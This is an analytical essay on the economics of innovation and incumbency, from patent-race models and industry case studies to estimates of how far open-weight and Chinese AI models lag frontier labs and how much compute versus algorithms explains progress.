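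But few incumbents are that safe. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens if an entrant might get the technology first. They treated the race for a patent like an auction, which the firm that spends most on research is certain to win. The incumbent earns 14 if it wins but only 5 if it loses and has to share the market, so it has 9 at stake. The entrant has only 5 at stake, so the incumbent can spend slightly more than 5, win the patent and keep its monopoly. This works whenever one firm alone earns more than two competitors earn together, as it does here (14 is more than 5 + 5).

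The result depends on strong assumptions, which Gilbert (2006) sets out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. Spending must buy the patent with near certainty, the patent must block every other way into the market, and the incumbent must start with no competitors.

In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Jennifer Reinganum (1984) dropped the assumption of certainty. In her model, a firm that spends more is likely to make the discovery sooner, but it never knows when. The chance that it has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−ht), where h rises with its spending. She concluded that when the invention is drastic, and for some smaller inventions too, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so wins the patent less than half the time.

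A simplified one-year version shows why. Let p be the entrant's chance of making the discovery this year and q the incumbent's. If both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the patent, and with a drastic invention the loser earns nothing. If the entrant fails, a discovery raises the incumbent's profit from 10 to 14. If the entrant succeeds, it raises the incumbent's expected profit from 0 to 7. The gains from making the discovery are therefore:

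incumbent: 4(1 − p) + 7p = 4 + 3p

entrant: 14(1 − q) + 7q = 14 − 7q

The entrant always gains at least 7, which is the most the incumbent can gain. The incumbent has less incentive because it has a good chance of keeping its old profit for another year if it does nothing.

If the entrant would only share the market, the same calculation gives 4 + 0.5p for the incumbent and 5 − 2.5q for the entrant. If both are equally likely to succeed, the entrant has more to gain when their chance of success is below one in three, and the incumbent does when it is higher.

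| Assumptions | Incumbent gains | Entrant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody threatens the incumbent; an entrant would take the whole market (Arrow) | 4 | 14 |
| The biggest spender is certain to win; a successful entrant shares the market (Gilbert and Newbery) | 9 | 5 |
| Each firm has a 20% chance; a successful entrant takes the whole market (simplified from Reinganum) | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Each firm has a 20% chance; a successful entrant shares the market | 4.1 | 4.5 |

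So an incumbent should be most at risk when the results of research are uncertain and the new technology would make the old one worthless, and safest when spending reliably produces results and the new technology is only somewhat better.

Another assumption that matters for AI is whether an entrant can sell what it invents. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that entrants that are better at research always win the patent race if they can sell their inventions. If the patent is worth 5 to the entrant and 9 to the incumbent, for example, both are better off if the entrant invents the technology and sells it for 7. The incumbent still ends up with the technology, much as Microsoft, Amazon and Google ended up with the teams of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI.

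It also matters whether past research gives a firm a head start. In Reinganum's model it doesn't, since only current spending counts. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) examines races in which experience accumulates. If the leader can always respond in time, a follower can't win and may as well drop out. It keeps competing only if it has some way to jump ahead. But a large lead can also cause a firm to put less effort into research. Gilbert describes a 2003 model by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader relies on what it already knows while the follower spends more to catch up.

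AI research has some of both features. Scaling laws made the benefits of a larger model fairly predictable, which favours whoever has the most money and experience. The success of a new training method or product was much harder to predict.

### When incumbents try and fail

In these models, a firm that wants a technology enough can at least compete for it on equal terms. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) studies an industry in which established firms wanted the new technology, paid for it and still failed.

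The industry made photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Henderson and Clark collected the research costs and sales of every product development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic technology hardly changed in that time. Light shone through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. But the arrangement of the parts changed four times, and a different firm came out on top each time:

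| Type of aligner | Leading firm's share of sales | Share of the previous type's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, not among the main sellers |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares cover all sales of each type up to 1986, when second-generation steppers were still new, so the last row is less certain.

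In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. Contact tends to damage the mask, so Kasper brought out a machine that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer. The gap had to be extremely even, which depended on how the gap-setting mechanism worked with the rest of the machine, but Kasper only slightly modified its old mechanism. When customers complained about errors, its engineers blamed the way customers processed their wafers, because that had been the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners. The engineers also examined Canon's competing machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own, overlooking the redesigned gap mechanism that made it better. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

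Henderson and Clark argue that a company organises itself around the product it makes. It has a team for each component, and the teams learn what to tell each other and what to ignore. An *architectural innovation* changes how the components work together but leaves most of the components alone. The company's habits are then wrong in ways that are hard to notice from inside, while an entrant has no such habits to unlearn.

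The replacement effect explains little of this, because in nearly every case the established firm invested heavily in the next type of machine. Established firms in the industry spent more than entrants on small improvements, but their research on radical ones was significantly less productive.

The evidence comes from one industry, and many of the interviews covered events from ten or twenty years earlier, which people may have remembered as simpler than they were. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and several changes of top management. Still, the same thing happened to one leader after another, so bad luck at a single company doesn't explain it well.

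### Disk drives and disruption

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) studied the hard disk drive industry because it changed so fast. Of the 17 firms that made disk drives in 1976, only IBM's business survived until 1995. Another 129 firms entered during that time, and 109 of them failed.

Christensen's explanation is that established firms followed their best customers. Those customers did not want the new, smaller drives, which held less data. But the drives suited a new kind of computer, whose makers bought them from entrants, and they then improved until they were good enough for the incumbents' customers too. Christensen called this *disruptive* innovation. For example, Seagate's engineers had prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive in 1985. The company showed them to makers of desktop computers, who wanted more capacity, and shelved the project. Conner Peripherals sold 3.5-inch drives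 for portable computers instead and grew very quickly.

The historian Jill Lepore attacked this account in her New Yorker article *The Disruption Machine* (2014). She noted that Seagate, supposedly a victim of disruption, was the largest company in the industry in 1997 and had bought Conner the year before. Slate (2014) reports that she found similar problems with Christensen's other main examples, which were mechanical excavators, department stores and steel. Christensen replied that his later work had already dealt with her objections and, according to the economist John Kay, accused her of a "criminal act of dishonesty". Slate's Will Oremus, quoted in EdSurge (2014), thought Lepore had picked her examples as selectively as Christensen had picked his.

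Both sides have a point about Seagate. It hesitated and lost the lead in one generation of products, 3.5-inch drives, but it recovered and stayed in business.

A wider check by Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh in 2015 went against Christensen. They asked experts about 77 cases that he and a co-author had used as examples of disruption, and only seven of the cases (9%) had all four features that the theory requires. One of those features is an incumbent that could have responded but didn't, and in many of the other cases the incumbent had no realistic way to respond.

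Disk drives also allow a direct test of the models. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to separate the effect Arrow described from the one Gilbert and Newbery described. Incumbents had a strong motive to innovate before entrants did and could do so at lower cost, but they still moved later. Igami estimates that their reluctance to compete with their own products accounts for at least 51% of the delay. The figure depends on Igami's model, but it suggests that both effects were real in this industry and that Arrow's was stronger.

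Google's hesitation over its chatbot looks more like the disk drive case than the lithography case. Google had the technology and the skills, but it had a very profitable search engine that a chatbot might replace. It also worried that the chatbot's mistakes might hurt its reputation, so the replacement effect may be only part of the explanation.

Across many industries, Gilbert finds little evidence that monopolies produce more new products than competitive markets do, and some evidence that they produce fewer. There is modest support for the idea that large firms gain more from cheaper production methods, since they can apply each saving to more units.

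### How often do pioneers keep their markets?

To avoid hand-picking examples, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 kinds of product, publishing their results in 1993. Earlier studies had mostly surveyed companies that still existed, and these tended to describe themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis used old newspapers and magazines to find out who had sold each product first.

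"Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?" (1993) found that 47% of pioneers failed. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, and only 11% of them still led their markets. Companies that led while a market was starting to grow did much better, although they entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies long before Pampers, but Pampers made them cheap enough for everyday use.

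Most of these products were consumer goods, and 13 years is longer than the history of large language models. The study also measures something slightly different from Arrow's problem, since many pioneers were never large enough to be incumbents. Still, it suggests that being first with an invention protects a firm only weakly, and much less than being first to reach a mass market.

Keun Lee and Franco Malerba looked at how leadership passes between countries and their firms. Their 2017 framework draws on histories of mobile phones, memory chips, cameras, steel, medium-sized jets and wine. They argue that followers overtake when a "window of opportunity" opens, and they describe three kinds:

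- **Technology:** Nokia passed Motorola as mobile phones went from analogue to digital, then lost its lead when smartphones arrived.
- **Demand:** A new group of customers appears, or a slump makes the leaders cut back. South Korean makers of memory chips kept investing through downturns while Japanese ones hesitated.
- **Policy:** Governments subsidise local firms or change the rules in their favour.

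When a window of opportunity opens, a follower takes the lead only if it is ready and the leader responds badly. This fits the rise of OpenAI with large transformers and of Anthropic with coding agents. But windows are much easier to recognise afterwards. Lee and Malerba also chose industries in which the lead had changed hands, so their cases can't show how often followers fail when a window opens.

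### How Google overtook AltaVista and Yahoo

Google was once the newcomer in search. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, launched the search engine AltaVista in December 1995, partly to show how fast its machines were. Yahoo started as a hand-sorted list of websites and added search technology from other companies. By the late 1990s both had become "portals", with news, email and shopping. They earned money by showing advertisements, so they wanted visitors to stay.

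In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, two students at Stanford University, published a way to rank web pages by the links between them. They called it PageRank. The rank of page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C is the number of links on each of them, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link from a highly ranked page therefore counts for more, but a page with many links passes on less through each. A computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the ranks settle down. This worked much better than counting how often a search term appeared on a page, which website owners could easily manipulate.

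The founders published this a few months before they set up the company. Stanford patented the method and licensed it to Google, but competitors could have developed their own ways of using links, and some did. The portals had little reason to hurry, because a better search engine would send visitors away sooner. In 1999 the portal Excite turned down a chance to buy Google for less than $1 million. In 2000 Yahoo hired Google to run its searches, which introduced millions of people to a future competitor. Yahoo didn't switch to its own search engine until 2004.

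Google wasn't the first to find the best way to make money from search either. GoTo.com had already auctioned advertisements next to search results and charged for each click. Google adopted a similar system and improved it. GoTo.com, by then called Overture, sued over its patent, and Google settled in 2004 by giving shares to Yahoo, which had bought Overture.

Once Google was ahead, it used its profits to protect its position. It paid Apple and other companies to make Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, spending $26.3 billion in 2021 alone. A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through these payments. The founders' open paper let competitors learn how PageRank worked, but they could not easily copy Google's later improvements or its default position on phones.

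### Who profits from an invention?

In 1986, the economist David Teece proposed predicting such outcomes from how hard an invention is to copy (its appropriability) and who controls the complementary assets needed to bring it to market. The inventor has a good chance of profiting if copying is hard. But if copying is easy and another company controls complementary assets that are scarce, that company is likely to get most of the profit.

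A standard example is the CT scanner, which takes X-ray images in slices. The British company EMI introduced it in the early 1970s. But hospitals also needed training, repairs and support, which General Electric (GE) already provided for other equipment. GE soon built its own scanner, and EMI left the business within about eight years.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's two questions to generative AI. On copying, they thought patents would matter little, because Google had published the outline of the transformer, much software is too abstract to patent, and patent offices work slowly. Labs could still keep their weights and training data secret. They also had a lot of craft knowledge that textbooks seldom cover, such as how to choose settings for a training run. But the economists did not expect secrecy to keep entrants out for long, because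 staff take such knowledge with them when they change jobs.

They expected complementary assets to matter much more, and listed six: computing for training, the capacity to serve users, safety and governance work, benchmarks, private training data, and "data network effects", where a model gets better because more people use it. They thought a few large companies would control most of these, and newcomers would end up building applications on other companies' models, as app developers do on phones. Azoulay told MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace* that for the safety and other capabilities customers require, "the only games in town are the big players".

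Azoulay and colleagues hedged this forecast. They allowed that cheaper training methods could make some of the assets less valuable, and that the few dominant firms might include newcomers. They also saw some hope for competition in Meta's free release of its Llama weights, but doubted that Meta would continue if its interests changed.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, reached a similar forecast by looking at costs. If a model costs F to train and v to run for each user, the average cost with n users is

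F/n + v

Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, by one estimate. Spread over one million users, that is $100 each, but over 100 million users it is $1. This *economy of scale* lets a large lab charge less than a small one and still make a profit. There are also *economies of scope*. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so one company can serve both markets more cheaply than two companies that each train their own model.

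Vipra and Korinek thought that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. They expected one company or a few to lead, with intense competition behind the frontier, where more engineers and chips are good enough for the work. They also warned that leading labs might secure their position through exclusive deals with cloud companies, as OpenAI had done with Microsoft. But they thought that a lab that was first would have to keep spending on research, marketing and distribution to stay ahead.

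### How did the forecasts turn out?

By late 2026 the market was concentrated, as both papers had predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic earned far more from AI than China's leading labs did, and Anthropic had committed to paying the large cloud companies huge sums. There was also plenty of competition behind the frontier, where labs in China, Europe and the United States were giving away capable models.

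But no lab gained a monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models at or near the frontier, and the lead often changed hands. ChatGPT's enormous number of users did not keep OpenAI ahead in revenue, so any data network effects were too weak to secure its lead. OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, which looked like a barrier to competitors in 2023, later held OpenAI back.

The forecasts were wrong on two points in particular. First, serving users took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, whereas Vipra and Korinek had assumed that running models would cost little. In the formula above, v was large, and more users do not reduce it. Azoulay and colleagues were closer, citing a rough estimate that running ChatGPT might cost more each week than training GPT-4 had cost in total. Second, the fixed cost recurs, because a lab has to keep developing new models to stay at the frontier.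 That still favours large labs, but it also gives competitors a new opening every few months.

Large companies also shared their assets more readily than expected. Amazon and Google controlled computing and distribution, but they provided both to Anthropic, even though it competed with Google's own models. An incumbent that owns part of an entrant and sells it computing gets back some of what it loses when the entrant succeeds. If one cloud company had refused, it might also have achieved little, because several were competing for customers.

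Azoulay and colleagues were right to doubt that Meta could keep the field open by itself. After Llama fell behind, open weights remained widely available because Chinese labs released many of them.

A forecast of "a few dominant firms" is fairly hard to get wrong, and two or three years is a short time in which to test it. Whether it has held up also depends on which firms count as incumbents. OpenAI and Anthropic were newcomers compared with Google or Microsoft, so under the theory they should have struggled. But both were already leading labs when Azoulay and colleagues wrote, and no lab founded since 2022 has overtaken them.

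## How far behind are followers, and how much does compute explain?

Followers usually reach a given level of capability three to eight months after the leaders. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models and Chinese models. These groups overlap heavily because most leading Chinese labs release their weights and most leading American labs do not. Epoch AI has measured both groups on its capabilities index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and more recent models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity.

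| Follower | Source | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models | Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American one | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
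| Open-weight models in cybersecurity | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models in cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### How the lags were measured

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and it averaged four months over the whole period. To allow for measurement error, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

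That rule favors followers, because it can count a model as level with one that is probably better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress, since the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Six or seven months is probably a better estimate for early 2026 than four.

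For Chinese models, Epoch AI treated two scores as equal if they were within one point. The longest lag was fourteen months, from GPT-4's release until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. The two averages cover different years and use different rules, and in the earlier years the open-weight group also included Meta's Llama models, so the averages don't show that Chinese models are three months further behind than open-weight models.

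Raschka measured the lag by taking a follower's score and finding the first publicly available closed model that had matched it. The scores are from the "Progress Index" made by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

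A follower's lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model. Lags measured at release are therefore low points, and the average lag over time is higher. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

AISI wrote its own tests, which consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and attacks on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the network attacks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

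The later finding, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is at the upper end of AISI's range. The gap may have widened, or the tests may differ. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large gains in cybersecurity in April 2026. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would soon match them.

### Lags of individual labs

Epoch AI's published scores can also be used to estimate roughly how far behind individual labs are. The table lists one model from each of six labs, along with the first model in the index to reach the same score.

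| Model | Released | Score | Score first reached by | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | Grok 4 itself | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 2 months |
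| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |

A single lag can easily be wrong by several months. GLM-5.1 scored a tenth of a point below GPT-5, and the margin of error on each score is several points. With 0.2 points more, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been six months or less. Still, the differences between labs are informative. A year after the disappointing Llama 4, Meta, which had plenty of compute, was only two months behind. Anthropic was also two months behind by this measure, in a quarter when it was earning more than OpenAI.

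### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think open-weight models are catching up (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). They divide the history of language models into three eras, with different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of the era. In the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the era of agents, open-weight models matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after 6 months. By their calculation, the time has halved with each era.

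Three eras are a small sample for a trend. The first model of an era is also easier to match than the current frontier, because the leaders keep improving while followers catch up. Epoch AI's averages moved slightly the other way, from three months to four. The lag has probably stayed at a few months since 2023, rising or falling whenever someone releases an important model.

### Why the real lag may be longer

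All these figures compare released models, but the leading labs have better ones in-house. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and they estimate that a more recent delay at Anthropic was about 114 days.

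Followers also wait to release models after training them, but often for less time. Suppose a leader waits four months and a follower waits one. If the follower releases its model four months after the leader, it finished training seven months after the leader did. The four-month gap matters to a customer choosing between products, but a comparison of what the labs can build should use the seven-month gap.

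Some followers also tune their models for public benchmarks, for instance by training on practice tasks that closely resemble those in a well-known test. As evidence, Epoch AI points out that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work at their firm, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on some of their comparisons. AISI's tests, which are harder to prepare for, showed a lag of four to seven months, so the true lag does not seem to be years, at least in cybersecurity.

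The choice of index matters about as much. In autumn 2026, the best open-weight models were two to three months behind on Raschka's general index but six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

### The tenfold compute gap

These lags are short given the difference in resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Individual training runs can differ by a similar factor. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's comparable o1, though the o1 figure is little more than a guess.

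A lab with less compute can try to make up for it with better methods. Epoch AI doubts that this can close a tenfold gap, because the leaders can use most of the same methods. If a published technique halves the compute everyone needs for training, the gap is still tenfold. The leaders can also run more experiments, and several of the most important advances, including the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI forecasts that labs with a tenth of the compute will probably stay behind the frontier, though a big breakthrough could change that.

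### What the MIT study found

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from know-how. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

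- **y** is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after a correction for lucky guesses. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It is 0 for a score of 50% and about 2.2 for a score of 90%.
- **β₀** is a constant.
- **c** is the training compute, calculated as six operations per weight per token. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.
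- **δ** depends on which of three periods the model came out in. It captures methods that spread to all labs.
- **ν** depends on the developer. It captures a lasting advantage of one lab over others, the "secret sauce" of the title.
- **ε** is whatever remains, such as a good or bad decision in one training run.

An effect of size δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). For the last period, δ is 0.69 and β is 0.79, which gives a factor of about 7.5. A given score therefore took about 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024, so compute efficiency improved roughly 3.5-fold a year.

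For the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their data from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of 2.5 on the equation's scale:

| Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared by all labs | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |

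The contributions add up to slightly more than 2.5 because of rounding. Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, since GPT-4.5 did worse than its very large training run would predict. By a related calculation, compute accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80–90%. They conclude that a lab without access to rapidly growing compute is unlikely to stay in the lead.

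Below the frontier, know-how mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50. A small developer would need 60 times Microsoft's compute to match its results, but only 2.3 times DeepSeek's. Some of this efficiency may come from training small models on the outputs of larger ones, because c does not include the compute that went into the larger models. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth.

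We can learn little from the study about the labs that matter most here, because the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically significant. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, but the margin of error runs from a fifth to several hundredfold, so its methods may have been much better than everyone else's or no better at all.

### How solid is the 80–90% figure?

The biggest problem is the choice of models at the two ends. Llama 2 70B was the best model of its period in the data, but it was not at the frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by Epoch AI's estimates it used 26 times as much compute as Llama 2. Compute grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, but about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Starting from GPT-4, compute growth would contribute 1.8 on the equation's scale instead of 2.9.

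At the other end, GPT-4.5 was not clearly the frontier either, because by early 2025 the strongest available models were reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left those out because their data did not include the compute these models use while answering. They report that including ten of them makes frontier progress less dependent on compute, though compute is still the largest factor.

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and got similar results, but this meant leaving out the largest closed models.

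The value of β is also doubtful for large models, because most of the 809 models are small. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times as much compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that value, the shared gain in efficiency is about fiftyfold instead of 7.5-fold, and compute explains about 1.7 of the 2.5-point rise. This estimate uses only 61 models and is very noisy, but it comes from the part of the data nearest the frontier.

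Finally, most of the results rest on one benchmark. A check using a set of hard mathematics problems gave an 11-fold shared gain and a compute share of about 75%. Compute was clearly important up to early 2025, and probably the most important factor, but a share of 80–90% looks too high.

### Anthropic's claim that algorithms matter more

Two co-founders of Anthropic gave a very different account in December 2026. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Both men had worked on the 2020 scaling laws, which persuaded many people that compute was what mattered.

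"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Anthropic also has some interest in presenting itself as unusually efficient. But Epoch AI's figures for several labs show the same pattern:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Score |
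|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but compute in the final training run seems unlikely to explain the scores. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 with about three times the compute. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with less than a tenth of the compute.

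Much of the change came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's article compares models by their loss, or prediction error, after pretraining and by Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, the last model in the MIT data, had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. It therefore had the best pretraining of the three, but not the best overall performance.

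### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts could both be right, each about its own period. Mertens and colleagues studied non-reasoning models up to March 2025, when labs were still improving their models largely by making them bigger. Kaplan described a period that includes the rise of reasoning models and agents.

They also count different things. The MIT equation includes only the compute that trained the model itself, and McCandlish's figure of 10²⁶ is also for single models. But labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which use more compute than the final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

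(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same researchers but a tenth of the compute, a lab would progress about 35% as fast. That figure depends on assumed exponents, but few people would dispute that experiments need chips. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. So even when most of a lab's progress comes from better algorithms, it may have needed its compute to find many of them.

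Some algorithms also work better at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that methods that help equally at every scale had produced less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, about 10% of the total improvement. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that cuts the cost of a small training run by 10% and that of a very large one by 75%. A follower with less compute would gain less from copying such a technique than the leader did from using it.

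The causes of progress over time can differ from the causes of the gap between labs. If all labs adopted every new method at the same moment, better methods could explain most of the progress from one year to the next, while compute explained the whole gap between leader and follower.

### How long a lag should a tenfold gap cause?

A simple calculation shows how compute and methods combine. It needs two growth rates, and both are uncertain.

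*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that Anthropic's compute spending rose about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2026, and OpenAI's about threefold. Because chips also get cheaper for a given amount of work, the number of operations has probably grown faster than spending.

Estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year differ widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about threefold a year, based on models up to 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues raised the estimate to about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025.

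The last estimate compares each model with the later model that matched it using the least compute. A reply to the same LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argued that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do, so later models could match them with far less. That is an advantage for followers, but it makes the estimate exaggerate how fast the best methods were improving. Sixfold seems a reasonable middle value.

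Now take an imaginary follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. Both labs' compute grows k-fold a year. Methods improve efficiency g-fold a year, and the follower gets each method d years after the leader. If capability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, the follower's capability at time t is the leader's at time t − L when

−ln 10 + t ln k + (t − d) ln g = (t − L)(ln k + ln g)

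Solving for L, the lag in years, gives

L = (ln 10 + d ln g) / (ln k + ln g)

The table shows some results, with k = 4 throughout:

| Compute gap | Yearly gain from methods (g) | Delay in getting methods (d) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 6 | None | 8.7 months |
| Tenfold | 6 | 6 months | 12.1 months |
| Tenfold | 3 | None | 11.1 months |
| Tenfold | 16 | None | 6.6 months |
| Threefold | 6 | None | 4.1 months |

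Google DeepMind reportedly embargoed some of its research papers for six months. In this example, that delay would add 3.4 months to the lag if followers had no other way to learn the methods. Each month of delay adds only a little over half a month because the rest of the leader's progress comes from growing compute, and the follower's compute is growing too. Secrecy would help the leader, but much less than its tenfold advantage in compute does.

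The observed lags are mostly four to seven months, shorter than the 8.7 months the formula gives even if methods spread instantly. If methods did spread instantly, a six-month lag would imply that the follower's disadvantage was about fivefold, not tenfold. Something must be helping followers or making them appear closer to the leaders than they are.

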